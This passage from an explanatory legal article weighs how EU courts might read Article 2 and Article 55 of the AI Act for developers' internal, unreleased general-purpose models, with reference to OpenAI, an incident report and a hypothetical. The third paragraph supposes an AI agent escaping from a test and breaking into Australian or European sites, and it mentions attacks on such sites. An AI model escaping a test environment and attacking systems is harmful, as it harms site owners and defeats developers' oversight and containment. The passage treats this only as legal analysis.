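Opening proceedings would not settle the meaning of Article 2, because the Commission would only be starting to build its case. Even a final decision might not settle it, since the Commission could limit the case to GPT-5.6 Sol, the release of Opus 4.6 or the missing report on the May incident. Those cases would be easier to win, and they would establish that a model on sale stays covered when its developer tests it internally. They would leave largely open whether the law covers a model that no one outside the company ever receives.

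If the Commission fined OpenAI over its research model, OpenAI could challenge the fine in the EU courts, whose interpretation would bind the Commission. If the judges sided with the lawyers, developers would have no duties under Article 55 for a model they never supply, and only new legislation could change that. If the judges accepted the whole-life reading, the duty would begin with pre-training. The Commission would then have to work out how to supervise models it may never have heard of, and how secure a test has to be.

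A ruling that followed the unnamed official's version would make the duty depend partly on where the victims are. Virkkunen has spoken of attacks on European, Australian and American sites. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into only the Australian sites, the developer might not have breached the duty, even if it had taken the same precautions as a developer whose agent broke into European ones.

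None of these rulings would give Irregular a duty of its own or require the Lyon company to assess what Ferret can do. The cases concern developers of general-purpose models, and the courts can interpret Article 55 only for those it covers.
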